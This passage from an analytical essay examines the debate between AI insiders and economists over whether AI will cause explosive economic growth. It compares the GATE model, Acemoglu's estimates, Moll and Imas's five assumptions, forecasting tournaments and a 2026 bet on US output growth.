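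Criticism from both sides is weak support for this conclusion, because opposite errors cancel only if they are about the same size and affect the same result. Greenblatt's objections mostly concern how fast AI improves, whereas Benzell and Fradkin's mostly concern how quickly better AI raises output. All three could be right, in which case full automation would arrive earlier, and growth would accelerate later, than in GATE's default run.

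Potlogea and Ho also define moderate confidence very broadly. In their examples, an extreme sceptic sees less than a 1% chance that growth above 30% a year will be possible by the end of the century, and an extreme optimist sees more than a 99% chance. People who put the chance at 3% and at 97% would both count as moderate, although they would make very different plans.

Their strongest evidence is that most of their simulations produced a large acceleration, even with extra bottlenecks. But those simulations assume that enough computing power will automate every task, and Benzell couldn't find settings that prevented fast growth. The share of simulations in which growth explodes therefore doesn't indicate how likely explosive growth is. Potlogea and Ho worried that adding more bottlenecks would force the result they wanted. The concern is fair, but leaving bottlenecks out by default also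 affects the result.

GATE does make it harder to argue that economic theory rules out explosive growth. Some of the best-known sceptics now agree that it doesn't.

### From a tenth of a point to 30%

In October 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035 and divided the forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists in his collection expect AI to add less than 3% a year to growth, while the insiders expect much more, some as much as 30%.

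Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year is at the bottom of the range. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, contrasts it with Epoch's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% "once certain preconditions are met". Epoch's figure is for an economy in which AI can already do 30% of tasks, whereas Acemoglu estimates how much work AI will take over in ten years, and his 2024 figures imply 4.6% of tasks. If AI took over that share of tasks in GATE, output would rise by at most 9% in total, or less than 1% a year. Much of the gap between 20% and 0.1 points therefore comes from different beliefs about how much AI will do.

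Acemoglu has remained sceptical. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. He noted that employment in customer service, a common candidate for automation, had barely changed.

He thinks AI is likely to displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim's *AI’s Economic Reckoning* (2026). This is compatible with his low growth estimate, because AI could displace many workers while doing their work only slightly more cheaply. With the cost savings he assumed in 2024, productivity would rise by only about 1.4% if AI took over 10% of tasks.

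### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

In September 2026, Moll and Imas published a longer case against fast growth. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they don't count as extreme sceptics by Potlogea and Ho's definition.

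They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. They expect most people would give a lower figure this way than if asked about growth directly. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years already takes growth of 4.7% a year. The table applies this exercise to several forecasts, including two that Moll and Imas quote from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It assumes that each growth rate lasts 15 years, which the forecasters don't necessarily expect.

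| Forecast | Growth per year | Size of the economy after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 1.35 times |
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 1.37 times |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 4 to 8 times |
| GATE's default run in 2027 | 23% | 22 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 51 times |

The exercise clarifies what a forecast implies, but it can't show which row is right, because people's sense of a plausible income in 15 years comes from living in slow-growing economies. Besiroglu had made a similar point in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He argued that growth today is much faster than it was before the industrial revolution, and that many countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. But catching up is easier because those countries could copy existing technology.

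Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model, such as their own extended Solow model, can produce explosive growth. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which have to hold in the real economy. GATE makes four of them.

| Assumption | In GATE |
|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy | Yes. Companies use AI as soon as it can do a task and is worth running |
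| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Yes. There is only one kind of output, and AI eventually does every task |
| Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | Yes. The planner consumes or invests everything |
| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Yes. The model has no such incidents |
| AI automates research, and technology improves explosively | No. Progress depends on research spending, and general productivity is fixed |

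The second assumption needs explaining. An economy's growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by the sector's share of spending. If AI doubles output in sectors that receive 20% of spending, while everything else grows by 2%, the whole economy grows by almost 22%. But if the automated products become so cheap that they receive only 5% of spending, the same doubling produces growth of about 7%. Most spending would by then go to things that AI can't fully produce. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services in which the human relationship matters, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

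The last row of the table shows that GATE produces explosive growth without the fifth assumption, which counts against their claim that all five have to hold. The others don't have to hold completely, either. GATE still gives 12% growth with 40% of tasks automated when displaced workers can't move and investors are doubtful. The first assumption seems the most important for the next 10 to 15 years, because slow adoption would delay growth even if the other four held.

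Moll and Imas also suggest that AI insiders may expect so much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, want their predictions to be true, or find the mathematics of growth theory seductive. These reasons could explain a mistake, but they don't show that insiders have made one. The first could also apply to economists, who may be extrapolating from careers spent studying 2% growth.

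Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to include "economic doublings" in their expectations for the 2030s. Moll and Imas treat this as a growth rate of 100% a year, which seems uncharitable, because two doublings in ten years would require growth of only about 15% a year.

### Why neither side persuades the other

One explanation for the split, from Coey, is that economists take weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do. Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 debate, doubts that understanding each other's arguments better would bring the two sides closer. In Asterisk he describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The superforecasters' median answer was 5% and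 the experts' was 25%. Participants then read each other's reasoning and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%.

In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and had to summarise them to their opponents' satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

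Clancy concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to change their minds much. Their starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence, almost none of it about AI. The size of the gap supports his conclusion, because a superforecaster moving rationally from 2.5% to 25% would need evidence 13 times as likely to appear in a world heading for such growth as in one that isn't. An economic model whose most important inputs are guesses can hardly provide such evidence. Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, changed their minds because of it, but Benzell and Fradkin, who only read it, did not.

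More models of the same kind may add little evidence. A guest on the podcast Epoch After Hours says that the debate has concentrated on Jones's growth model, in which only a shortage of research holds back technology. GATE uses Jones's equation for chips and algorithms, and Jones and Tonetti's model also starts from that theory, so the two models could share a mistake. Data on adoption and output would be more independent evidence.

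Some of the people involved have bet on those data. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms they agreed on in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year by the end of 2033. They have staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho (not Epoch's Anson Ho). Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a recovery from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

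At those odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll's side should think the chance is lower and MacAskill's side that it is higher, but we can't tell from the bet by how much. Moll could believe the chance is 15% and still expect to make money, so his stake is weaker evidence of his confidence than the words "extremely unlikely". People who expect AI to make everyone rich should also want better odds than these, because they would need the money less if they won.

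In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, US output grows by 15.4% in 2030, which would be close to the bet's threshold after subtracting population growth. If the United States matched the 23% world growth in GATE, the 2027 figures would settle the bet. MacAskill's side pays if no quarter has qualified when the government publishes its first estimate for the end of 2033, probably in early 2034.
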